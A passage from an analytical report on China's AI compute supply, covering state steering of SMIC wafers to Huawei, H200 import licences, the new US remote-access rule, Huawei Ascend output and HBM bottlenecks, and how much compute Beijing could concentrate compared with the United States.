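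Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan (2025) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *America's semiconductor restrictions are biting in China* that the government had begun intervening in how SMIC's output is distributed, trying to put Huawei's needs first. They cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, so the article is decent evidence that officials intervene but poor evidence of how much difference they make. Later retellings make stronger claims. TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch* says the authorities are "rationing" output and directing it to Huawei, while Tom's Hardware's *China officials overseeing allocation of high-end AI chips, prioritizing homegrown options* extends their role to the remaining high-end chips in general.

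According to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, in March 2023 the government reportedly put Huawei, SMIC and two equipment makers at the centre of a drive for chip self-reliance. This account is plausible given what came before it.

Wei and colleagues reported that other Chinese technology companies fought over the remaining domestic capacity and that some labs smuggled in Nvidia chips. MetaX, a chip designer in Shanghai, turned to older manufacturing technology and linked several smaller chips together, which uses much more electricity. The AI lab DeepSeek delayed a model earlier in 2025 because it was short of chips. This shows that supplies were tight, but not that Huawei's priority caused the delay, because DeepSeek buys or rents finished chips and doesn't order wafers from SMIC.

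By July 2026, the queue for SMIC's 7-nanometre capacity had grown to 15 chipmakers (Liang and Li, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, 2026). SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter and 97.3% in the third. These rates cover all its production lines, including old ones that make no AI chips, but other evidence also suggests that advanced capacity is scarce. An analyst quoted in Zheng Chenye's *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026), a report in the Chinese weekly *Economic Observer*, says customers have already claimed nearly all of the country's advanced capacity for the first half of 2027. SMIC's co-chief executive said the company had slowed its own engineering and research work to deliver urgent orders.

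SMIC has also been raising prices, so officials alone do not decide who gets wafers. The *Economic Observer* found foundry capacity shifting towards high-margin products and the largest customers. A supply-chain source told the paper that Huawei would deliver the largest share of Chinese AI chips in 2027, followed by Alibaba's T-Head, with the rest spread much more thinly among other suppliers. That ranking is consistent with state direction, but Huawei is a huge customer and might well have come first in an ordinary market.

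### Shareholdings, instructions and approved lists

Beijing influences SMIC partly through ownership. The Big Fund, a national semiconductor investment fund that Beijing set up in 2014, is among the state-backed investors with large stakes in SMIC. The fund may also be extending its influence to companies that use chips. In May 2026, *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a Chinese industry digest, relayed a report that the fund was leading DeepSeek's first funding round at a valuation of $45 billion.

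A shareholder can influence who runs a company and which factories it builds, but informal instruction probably matters more in deciding whose wafers are processed next month. Managers who rely on the state for capital and permits have good reason to comply when an official tells them to put one customer first. Officials need no law or public quota to do this, which makes the effect hard to measure. CSIS describes Huawei as having a privileged position from which to shape semiconductor policy, so when Beijing appears to direct chips to Huawei, it may sometimes be responding to Huawei's lobbying.

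By November 2025 the government had used procurement rules to bar foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, according to TrendForce and Tom's Hardware. The ban sent more buyers to domestic suppliers, which were already short of chips. TrendForce suggests the policy might be backfiring, and cites Saif Khan, a former American official, who thought Chinese output would fall short of demand even if it were five times the estimated level.

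On 26 May 2026, China gave buyers that have to avoid foreign chips a list of acceptable Chinese ones. Two state evaluation centres, one for information security and one for the protection of secrets, cleared nine AI chips as "secure and reliable" for three years. Li (2026), in *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List*, names two each from Huawei and T-Head, and one each from Biren, Hygon, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads. In practice, government agencies and central state-owned enterprises use the list to choose which chips to buy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list*. These enterprises include the three telecom carriers that build much of the national computing network.

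Cambricon, Enflame and Baidu's Kunlunxin are not on the list, but they may not have been rejected. A source told the *South China Morning Post* that companies choose whether to submit their chips for testing. Cambricon had also appeared alongside Huawei on a separate procurement list the previous December.

The list neither requires anyone to buy a particular chip nor reserves wafers at SMIC. If anything, it works against the reported priority for Huawei, because it gives public buyers seven approved suppliers that compete for the same production lines. That may be sensible industrial policy, but a state that wanted one very large training run would do better with many copies of one chip than with seven designs that use different software.

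### Nvidia's H200 at the border

Beijing controls imports more directly than other chip supplies, because an import licence can name the company that will use the chips. The test case is Nvidia's H200, which has more memory than the H100 but counts as one H100e because its peak arithmetic rate is the same.

Washington was first to ease its limits on selling AI accelerators to China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, published *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which said it would consider such sales case by case. ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), citing data obtained by Bloomberg, reports that by May BIS had approved the sale of 272,000 Nvidia and AMD accelerators to Chinese customers, including Tencent, Alibaba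 and Baidu.

In July an American official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing had been blocking imports until August, when ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under case-by-case import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* (Tom's Hardware) reports that this meant Hong Kong, which cannot supply enough electricity to run them.

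Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in its third quarter. On 17 November it told analysts that it was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its forecast, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg reprint. If bulk prices were $25,000 to $35,000 a chip, the quarter's sales would come to roughly 70,000 to 100,000 chips. That is at most about 5% of the 2.2 million H100e that China plausibly had in mid-2026.

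EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) gives a much larger figure, an estimated 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong for permission to move on. This is hard to believe as a count of chips Nvidia sold under licence. Dividing $2.4 billion by 600,000 gives $4,000 a chip, but the same article reports that a university paid 437,350 yuan (about $64,000) each for two H200s in October. Deliveries before the quarter had been trivial, so earlier sales can't explain the gap. The figure may include orders or chips from other channels, or it may be wrong.

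At the end of November 2026, the United States formally permits H200 sales to China and Beijing permits small quantities, but Nvidia is not shipping. One company's full allowance of 100,000 H200s would have been enough for a 100-day training run of about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If Beijing's main aim had been a very large run as soon as possible, it would have hurried the chips to a site with enough power. Instead it let a few through and kept most of them off the mainland, probably to protect demand for Chinese chips and avoid renewed dependence on an American supplier.

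### Chips rented abroad

Chinese labs could also get good hardware by renting it in another country. American rules had restricted direct purchases since November 2023, and a Chinese company needed an American licence to buy advanced chips even for a site in Malaysia. BIS repeated this requirement in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to *Enforcement pause has limits*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But a cloud operator from outside China could buy the chips and let the Chinese company use them over the network. This gave Chinese labs access to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which are much faster than anything Nvidia could legally sell them.

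The *Economic Observer* found that large Chinese internet and AI companies had planned or deployed nearly 100,000 chips in overseas training clusters, mainly Nvidia's Blackwell B200. A B200 has about 2.3 times the H100's arithmetic rate, so this is up to 230,000 H100e. ChinaTalk estimated rented compute at about a million H100e. The two figures are compatible if Chinese companies use most of their rented compute for inference and recommendation, but the newspaper's figure also includes clusters that may never have opened.

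An American rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre, wherever it is, if the supplier knows the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. A new licence requirement also covers shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will pass chips on. American companies' own sites in those countries are exempt if the companies report on them.

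Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's note, gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. At the H100's 16-bit rate, the threshold works out at:

12,000,000 ÷ (989 × 16) ≈ 760 H100s

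That many H100s could hold a trillion-parameter model during training but could not train it at the frontier. Over 100 days at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a hundredth of what 100,000 H100s would do. Spreading the work among several small sites would not avoid the limit, because BIS adds together data centres that are networked to share resources.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, and BIS will consider applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users, are exempt. ByteDance could therefore keep a good deal of foreign hardware for TikTok, but switching those chips to training a large model would require a licence.

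The *Economic Observer* reports that several companies have already paused or changed overseas projects. Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026) reports that Moonshot, the lab behind the Kimi models, cancelled a $150 million contract to rent Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and that Tencent expects a delay to its Hunyuan model. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026) cites a brokerage report that leading Chinese model developers will adopt Huawei's and Alibaba's chips faster, although training advanced models on them remains hard.

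Even before the rule, Beijing couldn't have pooled this hardware with its own. It could have pressed ByteDance to lend its share of a Malaysian cluster to another Chinese lab, and that might have worked for a while. But the operator owns the machines, can refuse a change of tenant, and answers to the local government and to Washington. Beijing can't send officials to take over the building or ship the chips to Inner Mongolia. Under the new rule, an operator that cooperated would also risk losing its own supply of American chips. Rented compute is useful to Chinese companies while they have access to it, but a state planning a national training run would be unwise to rely on it.

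### More customers for the same foundry

The American rule also affects chips that Chinese companies design and foreign foundries make. Since January 2025 BIS had presumed that any logic chip made at 16 nanometres or below was a restricted AI chip. A Chinese designer could rebut this by getting a classification from BIS in advance, or by having the foundry or an approved packaging company certify that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The new rule ends certification for Chinese designers, who must now seek a classification or a licence.

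Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest chip foundry, has halted the affected orders, two people familiar with its guidance told Reuters. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), the story as carried by The Straits Times, reports that Chinese designers without a licence will generally have to use 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory (stacked memory that supplies data to an AI chip) or advanced packaging. TSMC will also examine orders from overseas subsidiaries and intermediaries.

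Reuters calls this one of the last routes to powerful Chinese AI processors. That may overstate the direct loss, because an H100 has 80 billion transistors and a chip limited to 30 billion could not match it. A separate source said some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process, but Reuters could not verify the terms. The *Economic Observer* expects high-end phone processors to be affected most directly, followed by chips for cars and fast optical links.

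The rule's indirect effect may matter more for AI. Designers that lose TSMC will turn to foundries in mainland China, whose advanced production lines are already full. Moving takes months because engineers must rework each chip to fit the new foundry's design rules. Phone and car companies will then compete with AI companies for the same wafers, and officials will have to decide more often who goes without. So the rule reduces China's total chip supply but makes Beijing's influence over SMIC more valuable.

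### Concentration or scarcity

Beijing has two very good places to intervene in chip supply, because it can influence the only advanced domestic foundry and license imports company by company. If it told SMIC to serve only Huawei for six months, and told Huawei to deliver everything to one campus, it could probably get a large and uniform cluster. Favouring Huawei already helps a little, since it puts more new chips on one design and one software system. Still, the rationing does not prove that Beijing could concentrate chips whenever it liked.

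Huawei is mainly a supplier that sells chips to telecom carriers, cloud companies and local governments, so the wafers SMIC steers to it end up in many different data centres. T-Head's share goes largely to Alibaba, whose chief executive said in November that its Qwen team was already training its next model on T-Head's chips. Beijing issued its first H200 import licences to ByteDance and Tencent separately. In each case the favoured companies get larger fleets of their own, but those fleets have no common scheduler and are not combined for a single training run.

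Scarcity explains this pattern better than a plan to concentrate compute does. Officials intervened when shortages became acute, and their interventions have kept several important companies supplied. If chips were plentiful, priority at SMIC would be worth much less, and so would the power to grant it. The shortage also means that sending chips to a national project would deprive Huawei's customers or Alibaba of supplies they had been counting on. The evidence doesn't rule out a harsher policy later, and Beijing already has some of the tools for one, but it has not so far used them to concentrate compute.

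A case in which officials took chips or computing time from one AI lab and gave them to another would be stronger evidence, but none of the accounts of SMIC's output, the H200 licences or the overseas clusters describes one. DeepSeek's chip shortage in 2025 would have been an obvious occasion for such a transfer, since the lab was famous and other companies had much larger fleets, yet the people who described the shortage mentioned a delayed model and no transfer. This is weak evidence that no transfer has happened, because officials could quietly ask a cloud company to rent machines to a rival on good terms and few outsiders would hear of it. But every intervention described so far concerns chips that had not yet reached a data centre.

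## Huawei's Ascend chips and the limits of Chinese fabrication

Beijing can steer new AI chips to the companies it favours, but the number of chips depends on a few Chinese factories that lack some of the best tools and parts. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese chip designers produce. Its Ascend output is therefore the best guide to how much domestic hardware a Chinese national project could count on.

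### From wafer to working chip

An AI chip is several pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package. Logic dies do the arithmetic, and stacks of memory dies beside them supply the data. Factories print both kinds on silicon wafers, cut the wafers up and send the working dies for assembly.

A lithography machine prints a die by projecting patterns of light onto the wafer, one layer at a time. The finer the pattern, the more transistors fit on the die. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and because of export controls none has reached mainland China, according to 虎嗅's *长鑫存储宣布第五代DRAM技术平台G5量产，工艺达1c节点级别* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet machines and splits each fine pattern into several coarser exposures. Each extra exposure takes time and adds another chance of misalignment. SMIC's best process in mass production fits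 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this two-to-one lead until 2030.

The controls on equipment have gaps. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a study for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) point out that the Dutch company ASML could still sell a machine capable of making 7-nanometre chips to buyers in China, including some SMIC sites. Japan and the Netherlands often match new American rules six months late or never, and Chinese buyers use the delay to stock up. Huawei is also building its own factories. It bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022, but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

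American restrictions on foreign foundries barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei, but Huawei evaded them for a time and obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies through an intermediary. Patel and colleagues expected this stockpile, or "die bank", to run out by the middle of 2026.

Some dies on every wafer have defects, and the share that work is called the yield. If defects land at random, yield falls exponentially as dies get larger. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip with an area of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those dies worked, the yield of an 800-square-millimetre die made on the same line would be:

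0.70^(800 ÷ 137) ≈ 0.12

Huawei seems to have made the dies in its latest chip smaller for this reason. The Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400. At the defect rate in the example, that change would raise the yield of each die from 18% to 35%. The smaller dies also leave the new chip with less computing power than the old one.

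High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Manufacturers etch vertical channels through thinned DRAM dies, fill the channels with copper and stack eight or more dies into a block. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and America's Micron dominate the market. In December 2024, the United States tightened its controls on selling advanced HBM to China. China's own suppliers are ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) and the much smaller XMC, and American controls cover some of the tools they need to make the vertical channels.

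Finally, a packaging company mounts the logic dies and memory on an interposer, a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring. China is strong in packaging. Firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have assembled other companies' chips for decades, and most of the tools for aligning and bonding dies fall outside the export controls. But a failure at this stage is expensive because it wastes good logic dies and scarce memory. Epoch AI puts Huawei's packaging yield at 80%.

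### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The *Wall Street Journal* has reported the same number as Huawei's own expectation. To get there, Epoch AI added up how many chips each source of memory could support:

| Chip | Units | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
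| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM stockpiled in 2024, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

Only 16% of the chips depend on Chinese HBM, and half use no HBM. The 950PR and 950DT have the same logic dies, but the 950PR's memory delivers 1.6 terabytes a second and the 950DT's delivers 4. Huawei sells the 950PR for the first stage of inference, when a model processes the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic and relatively little memory traffic. TrendForce describes the 950PR's memory as HBM that Huawei developed itself. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to the low-power memory in phones, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory modules too far from the logic dies for HBM.

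Huawei's 910C chips depend on a stockpile of foreign HBM. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks before the export controls of December 2024 took full effect. Patel and colleagues trace 11.4 million of them to Samsung, which shipped 7 million in the month between the announcement and the deadline. If 80% of the 13 million went to Huawei, it had 10.4 million stacks, each holding 16 gigabytes. Its production up to the end of 2025 would have used about 7.6 million of them, including those lost in packaging. Each 910C takes eight stacks, so the remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 350,000 chips, of which 280,000 would work. Huawei also used smuggled memory in its chips in 2025, which left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000.

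The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate. Analysts suspect two Samsung distributors of selling restricted memory to China. To estimate the amount, Epoch AI divided the distributors' above-normal revenue by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, a method it calls highly speculative. Patel and colleagues believed in 2025 that this route had closed but that others might exist.

The 1.5 million chips amount to 880,000 H100e. Each Ascend 950 counts for about half an H100, so the 1.07 million chips of that series contribute around 540,000. The 910Cs must supply the other 340,000, or nearly 40% of the compute from under 30% of the chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026, and that part of Huawei's output has no obvious successor. The 910Cs may also provide less compute than this total assumes. Their specifications imply nearly 80% of an H100's performance, but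 *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports that researchers at DeepSeek found only 60%.

Nvidia is expected to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the arithmetic rate, so its total compute is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, it would reach only 6%.

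Price is a smaller obstacle. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000, half the price of Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 offers over three times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters for much of inference.

### From memory stacks to H100-equivalents

Since HBM limits the number of Huawei's better chips, a count of stacks converts fairly directly into compute. Take a million stacks of 24 gigabytes, the size that fits the smaller version of the 950DT. Each chip has four stacks, and one package in five fails:

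1,000,000 ÷ 4 = 250,000 chips assembled

250,000 × 0.8 = 200,000 working chips

A 950DT does 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and an H100 does 1,979 trillion, so:

200,000 × (1,000 ÷ 1,979) ≈ 101,000 H100e

That works out at about ten stacks for each H100e, so a cluster equal to 100,000 H100s, the example used for a training run at the start, would take about a million stacks. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM need 1.2 million stacks and add only about 121,000 H100e.

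### What changes by 2028

Without the stockpile and the smuggled memory, Huawei's 2026 output would be the 121,000 H100e it can make with Chinese HBM. Nvidia's output is nearly 200 times as large. Epoch AI splits that gap into two factors. The first is how much usable HBM each company gets, which depends on how many wafers memory makers assign to HBM and what share of them end up in working chips. The second is how much arithmetic each company's chips do per gigabyte of memory.

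| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total compute (the two multiplied) | about 200× | about 100× |

The first factor shrinks because China's memory industry is growing from almost nothing. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the wafers it assigns to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of the memory in 2026 and 65% in 2028, and that it takes five months to turn a wafer into a finished chip. Under these assumptions, Huawei would make the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

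The second factor grows because Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's. Huawei plans to double its chips' performance with each of the next two generations, mostly by putting more silicon in each package, since SMIC's next process should raise transistor density by only about 20%. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, would be the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024.

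The 9× figure is less certain than the 11×. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's main chip of 2028, the Rubin Ultra, will have 256 gigabytes of memory. Early reports gave it a terabyte, but Nvidia is apparently considering much less because memory is in short supply. With a full terabyte and the same logic, the chip would have a quarter as much compute per gigabyte, so Nvidia's HBM supply would be enough for only a quarter as many chips, and the total gap would be nearer 25× than 100×. Huawei could also put less memory in each chip, but it would then need more logic dies from SMIC.

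Huawei compares better on memory bandwidth, where the gap narrows from 71× in 2026 to 32× in 2028, but arithmetic performance remains the better measure for a large training run.

Even with much more smuggling, Huawei's output would remain far below Nvidia's. Epoch AI tested an extreme case for 2028 in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supply to it. This would raise Huawei's output to about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's. The smuggled HBM would be worth more than $40 billion that year, even at a low price. That is absurdly high as an estimate of what smugglers could do, so the case is useful as an upper limit.

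Huawei's output could be much higher by 2030, although the evidence for this is much weaker. Epoch AI's rough scenario assumes that China starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year and uses 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, which is 12–18% of what Nvidia should make in 2028. The scenario relies on the Ascend 980, a chip for which Huawei has published no specifications. If the scenario proved right, Huawei would produce more compute every month than in the whole of 2026, which would be plenty for a national training project even if Nvidia stayed far ahead.

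Huawei plans to get around SMIC's density limit by stacking logic dies, which it calls LogicFolding. It has used LogicFolding in part of a 2026 phone chip and plans the first Ascend with it in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship stacked logic of its own. Stacking is harder with large dies because they are more likely to have defects, and both dies in a stack have to work. In the earlier example, 70% of dies the size of a phone chip work, so about half of two-die stacks would work, but only about 1% would if the dies were 800 square millimetres. Testing dies before bonding them would avoid much of that loss. Heat is also harder to manage in an AI chip, which draws hundreds of watts compared with about ten for a phone chip.

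### Logic or memory

Patel and colleagues argued in September 2025 that HBM was replacing logic wafers as Huawei's bottleneck. They estimated that SMIC could produce 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and thought 20,000 would be ample for Ascend chips. A wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. Even if only one in ten worked, 20,000 wafers a month would provide the logic for almost 1.7 million Ascend 950s a year, more than Huawei is making now.

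Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2026 was less accurate. They expected Chinese HBM to support only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, and Huawei to fall short of a million chips without more foreign memory. Epoch AI's estimate for chips with Chinese HBM is almost the same. The forecast was too low mainly because of the 950PR, which uses slower memory, and partly because of the leftover stockpile. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models. They may have been right about the quality of such chips, but Huawei decided to make them anyway.

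SMIC's production lines are full, but many other chipmakers want them, so they could be full even if Huawei is short of memory. Patel and colleagues noted that SMIC was under less pressure because Xiaomi and other phone companies could use TSMC. The American rule of November 2026 reduces that relief, so logic chips may become scarce again sooner than they expected.

The Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* has reported Chinese plans for a fivefold rise in advanced chip output. In 2027, such an expansion would probably leave Huawei with more logic dies than it has HBM for. It would be more useful towards the end of the decade, when memory is less scarce and Huawei could use the extra logic to raise the compute per gigabyte of memory.

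McGuire concludes that Huawei is falling further behind. Even on his most generous assumptions, in which Huawei makes 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, its output drops from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. He counts all of Huawei's chips, including those with foreign parts, whereas the estimate that the gap will shrink from 200× to 100× covers only chips with Chinese HBM, so the two results are compatible. If nothing replaces its stockpile of foreign parts, Huawei's total output would fall from nearly 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to about 1% in 2028, even as its purely domestic output doubled relative to Nvidia's from a very low base.

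McGuire also suggests, based on the weakness of the Ascend 950, that SMIC may have made few or none of the stronger 910 series and that TSMC made nearly all the dies. The 950's smaller dies are consistent with this, but they would also make sense if Huawei could produce large dies at SMIC but found them too wasteful.

### CXMT starts to make HBM3E

The memory forecasts depend heavily on CXMT, which moved faster than many expected. In October 2025, DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported that CXMT had sent Huawei samples of HBM3, while analysts placed CXMT three to four years behind the leaders. By August 2026, it was making small quantities of the next version, HBM3E, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*.

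The first details came in late October, when Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that only 20–30% of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to two people familiar with the plans. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. CXMT still intended to start limited production within two months, because Chinese chip designers could not get enough memory. HBM from unofficial channels could cost several times the normal price, and Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had raised the prices of their AI chips by 20–50%.

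The investment bank Morgan Stanley then reported that CXMT had begun mass production of HBM3E in November, at a yield of about 40%. The note is not public, and the earliest account of it is 快科技's *国产HBM3e内存终于量产了* (2026), a Chinese technology report of 5 December. *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%* (장, 2026), a Korean newspaper article, gives the same yield but probably draws on the same analysis. CXMT has not confirmed the report.

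*長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the fullest account. It includes a lower estimate from Nomura, which put the yield after final testing at about 25% two days before Morgan Stanley's note. The two banks may be measuring at different stages. CXMT's new Shanghai plant for stacking and packaging HBM has also been delayed from the middle of 2026 to the end of the year.

Morgan Stanley expects the yield to reach 50–70% by the second quarter of 2027, and Chinese HBM3E to supply about 800,000 AI chips that year. If those chips matched the 950DT, they would amount to roughly 400,000 H100e across all Chinese designers. If the yield stayed at 25%, the total would be half that or less. Even the higher figure is consistent with growth to a million H100e from Huawei in 2028, which supports Epoch AI's forecast. The bank also estimates that more than 80% of the AI chips China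 ships in 2027 will still not use Chinese HBM.

*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume. If CXMT began mass production only that month, few of its stacks can have ended up in finished chips by the end of the year, so the estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 looks high. Smaller runs of HBM3 may account for some of them. Removing all 240,000 would lower Huawei's total by only 14%.

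Huawei is also shipping HBM under its own name, but Downing found no named source for it. In February 2027 Huawei engineers will present a custom design at ISSCC, a leading conference on chip circuits. The design bonds five layers of whole wafers together and includes the circuits that control the memory. 李 (2026) explains in *华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战* that the conference accepts only designs that the engineers have built and measured in silicon. The device therefore exists, but this does not show that Huawei can make millions of them.

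Other Chinese firms are working on parts of the same problem. TrendForce reports that the memory maker YMTC is developing the vertical connections for HBM, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* lists three toolmakers, Naura, Maxwell and U-Preseason, that are designing machines to assemble the stacks. In September 2026, CXMT announced a fifth generation of ordinary DRAM, which it makes with four exposures per pattern instead of EUV. CXMT gets at least 50% more dies from each wafer, before accounting for defects, but 虎嗅 puts the memory's cost per bit above that of the three market leaders. 黄 (2026) reports in *11.95纳米，接近全球顶尖！长鑫科技深夜披露，第五代DRAM平台实现量产* that CXMT was not yet selling the new memory at scale and warned investors that yields would take time to improve.

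### What an order from Beijing could add

A central authority could take all of Huawei's 2026 output for one project. Of the 880,000 H100e, about 380,000 come from 950PRs, whose slow memory makes them poorly suited to training. The other 500,000 H100e could perform about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation, if Huawei's networks and software could keep the chips working together. That would be five times the compute in the example with 100,000 H100s, but it would leave Huawei's other customers with only 950PRs.

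Taking memory from Huawei's domestic rivals would add very little compute. Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu and Biren are all increasing production and also want CXMT's HBM. If the state gave Huawei everything that CXMT and XMC made in 2026, Huawei could build about 310,000 chips with Chinese HBM instead of 240,000. The extra 70,000 chips would equal about 35,000 H100e, but Cambricon and the others would lose the memory for about as many chips of their own. Redirecting the memory would help if the aim were one large, uniform cluster, but it would not increase China's total compute.

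An order to CXMT to make more HBM could do more over time. CXMT should be starting about 350,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, and 30,000 for HBM would be less than a tenth of that. Patel and colleagues estimate that China could make tens of millions of stacks a year with under half of CXMT's capacity. But converting a line to HBM takes specialised tools for making the vertical channels and for stacking, and CXMT did not have enough of them when they wrote. Conversion would also reduce the supply of memory for phones and computers during a worldwide shortage. Even with the tools in place, the first additional chips would appear about five months after the order.

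Importing chips would be quicker than making them. McGuire calculates that importing 3 million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than it could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. That is more than three years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate. But Beijing had let in only a few H200s before Nvidia stopped shipping them. An authority in Beijing can transfer chips between owners, but it can't gather more than China has made, stockpiled or imported.

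### American designs, Asian factories

The United States has far more chips than China, but it doesn't make most of them either. Nvidia relies on TSMC to manufacture its logic dies, and nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix took 50% of the world's high-bandwidth memory revenue and Samsung 33%, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited by Reuters. Micron, the only American supplier of the three, had 18%.

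Nvidia uses about half of the world's HBM and still doesn't have enough. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia is lowering the memory specification of its next flagship chip because of cost and limited supply. According to 林, Morgan Stanley puts the worldwide shortfall of DRAM at about 17% in 2026 and 15% in 2027. An American national project that needed new chips quickly would have to compete for the same memory, and additional HBM would have to come mainly from Korean factories.

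This makes Washington's position almost the reverse of Beijing's. The Chinese government can pressure SMIC's managers directly, but SMIC's best process is years behind TSMC's. American companies can buy from the best factories, but other governments have jurisdiction over those factories. Washington has some influence over them, partly because American firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research make important chipmaking tools. Samsung sold 7 million HBM stacks to China in the last month before the controls took effect, which shows how far a foreign supplier's interests can differ from American policy.

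If the United States lost access to Taiwan or Korea, it would get fewer new chips but keep the ones it already has. Nvidia is expected to produce 23 million H100e in 2026, more than the 20 million the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025. If deliveries stopped tomorrow, the United States could still do a very large training run on the hardware already in its data centres. Within a year, though, it would have missed out on an amount of new compute comparable to all it owned in 2025.

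## Training one model across many sites and mixed chips

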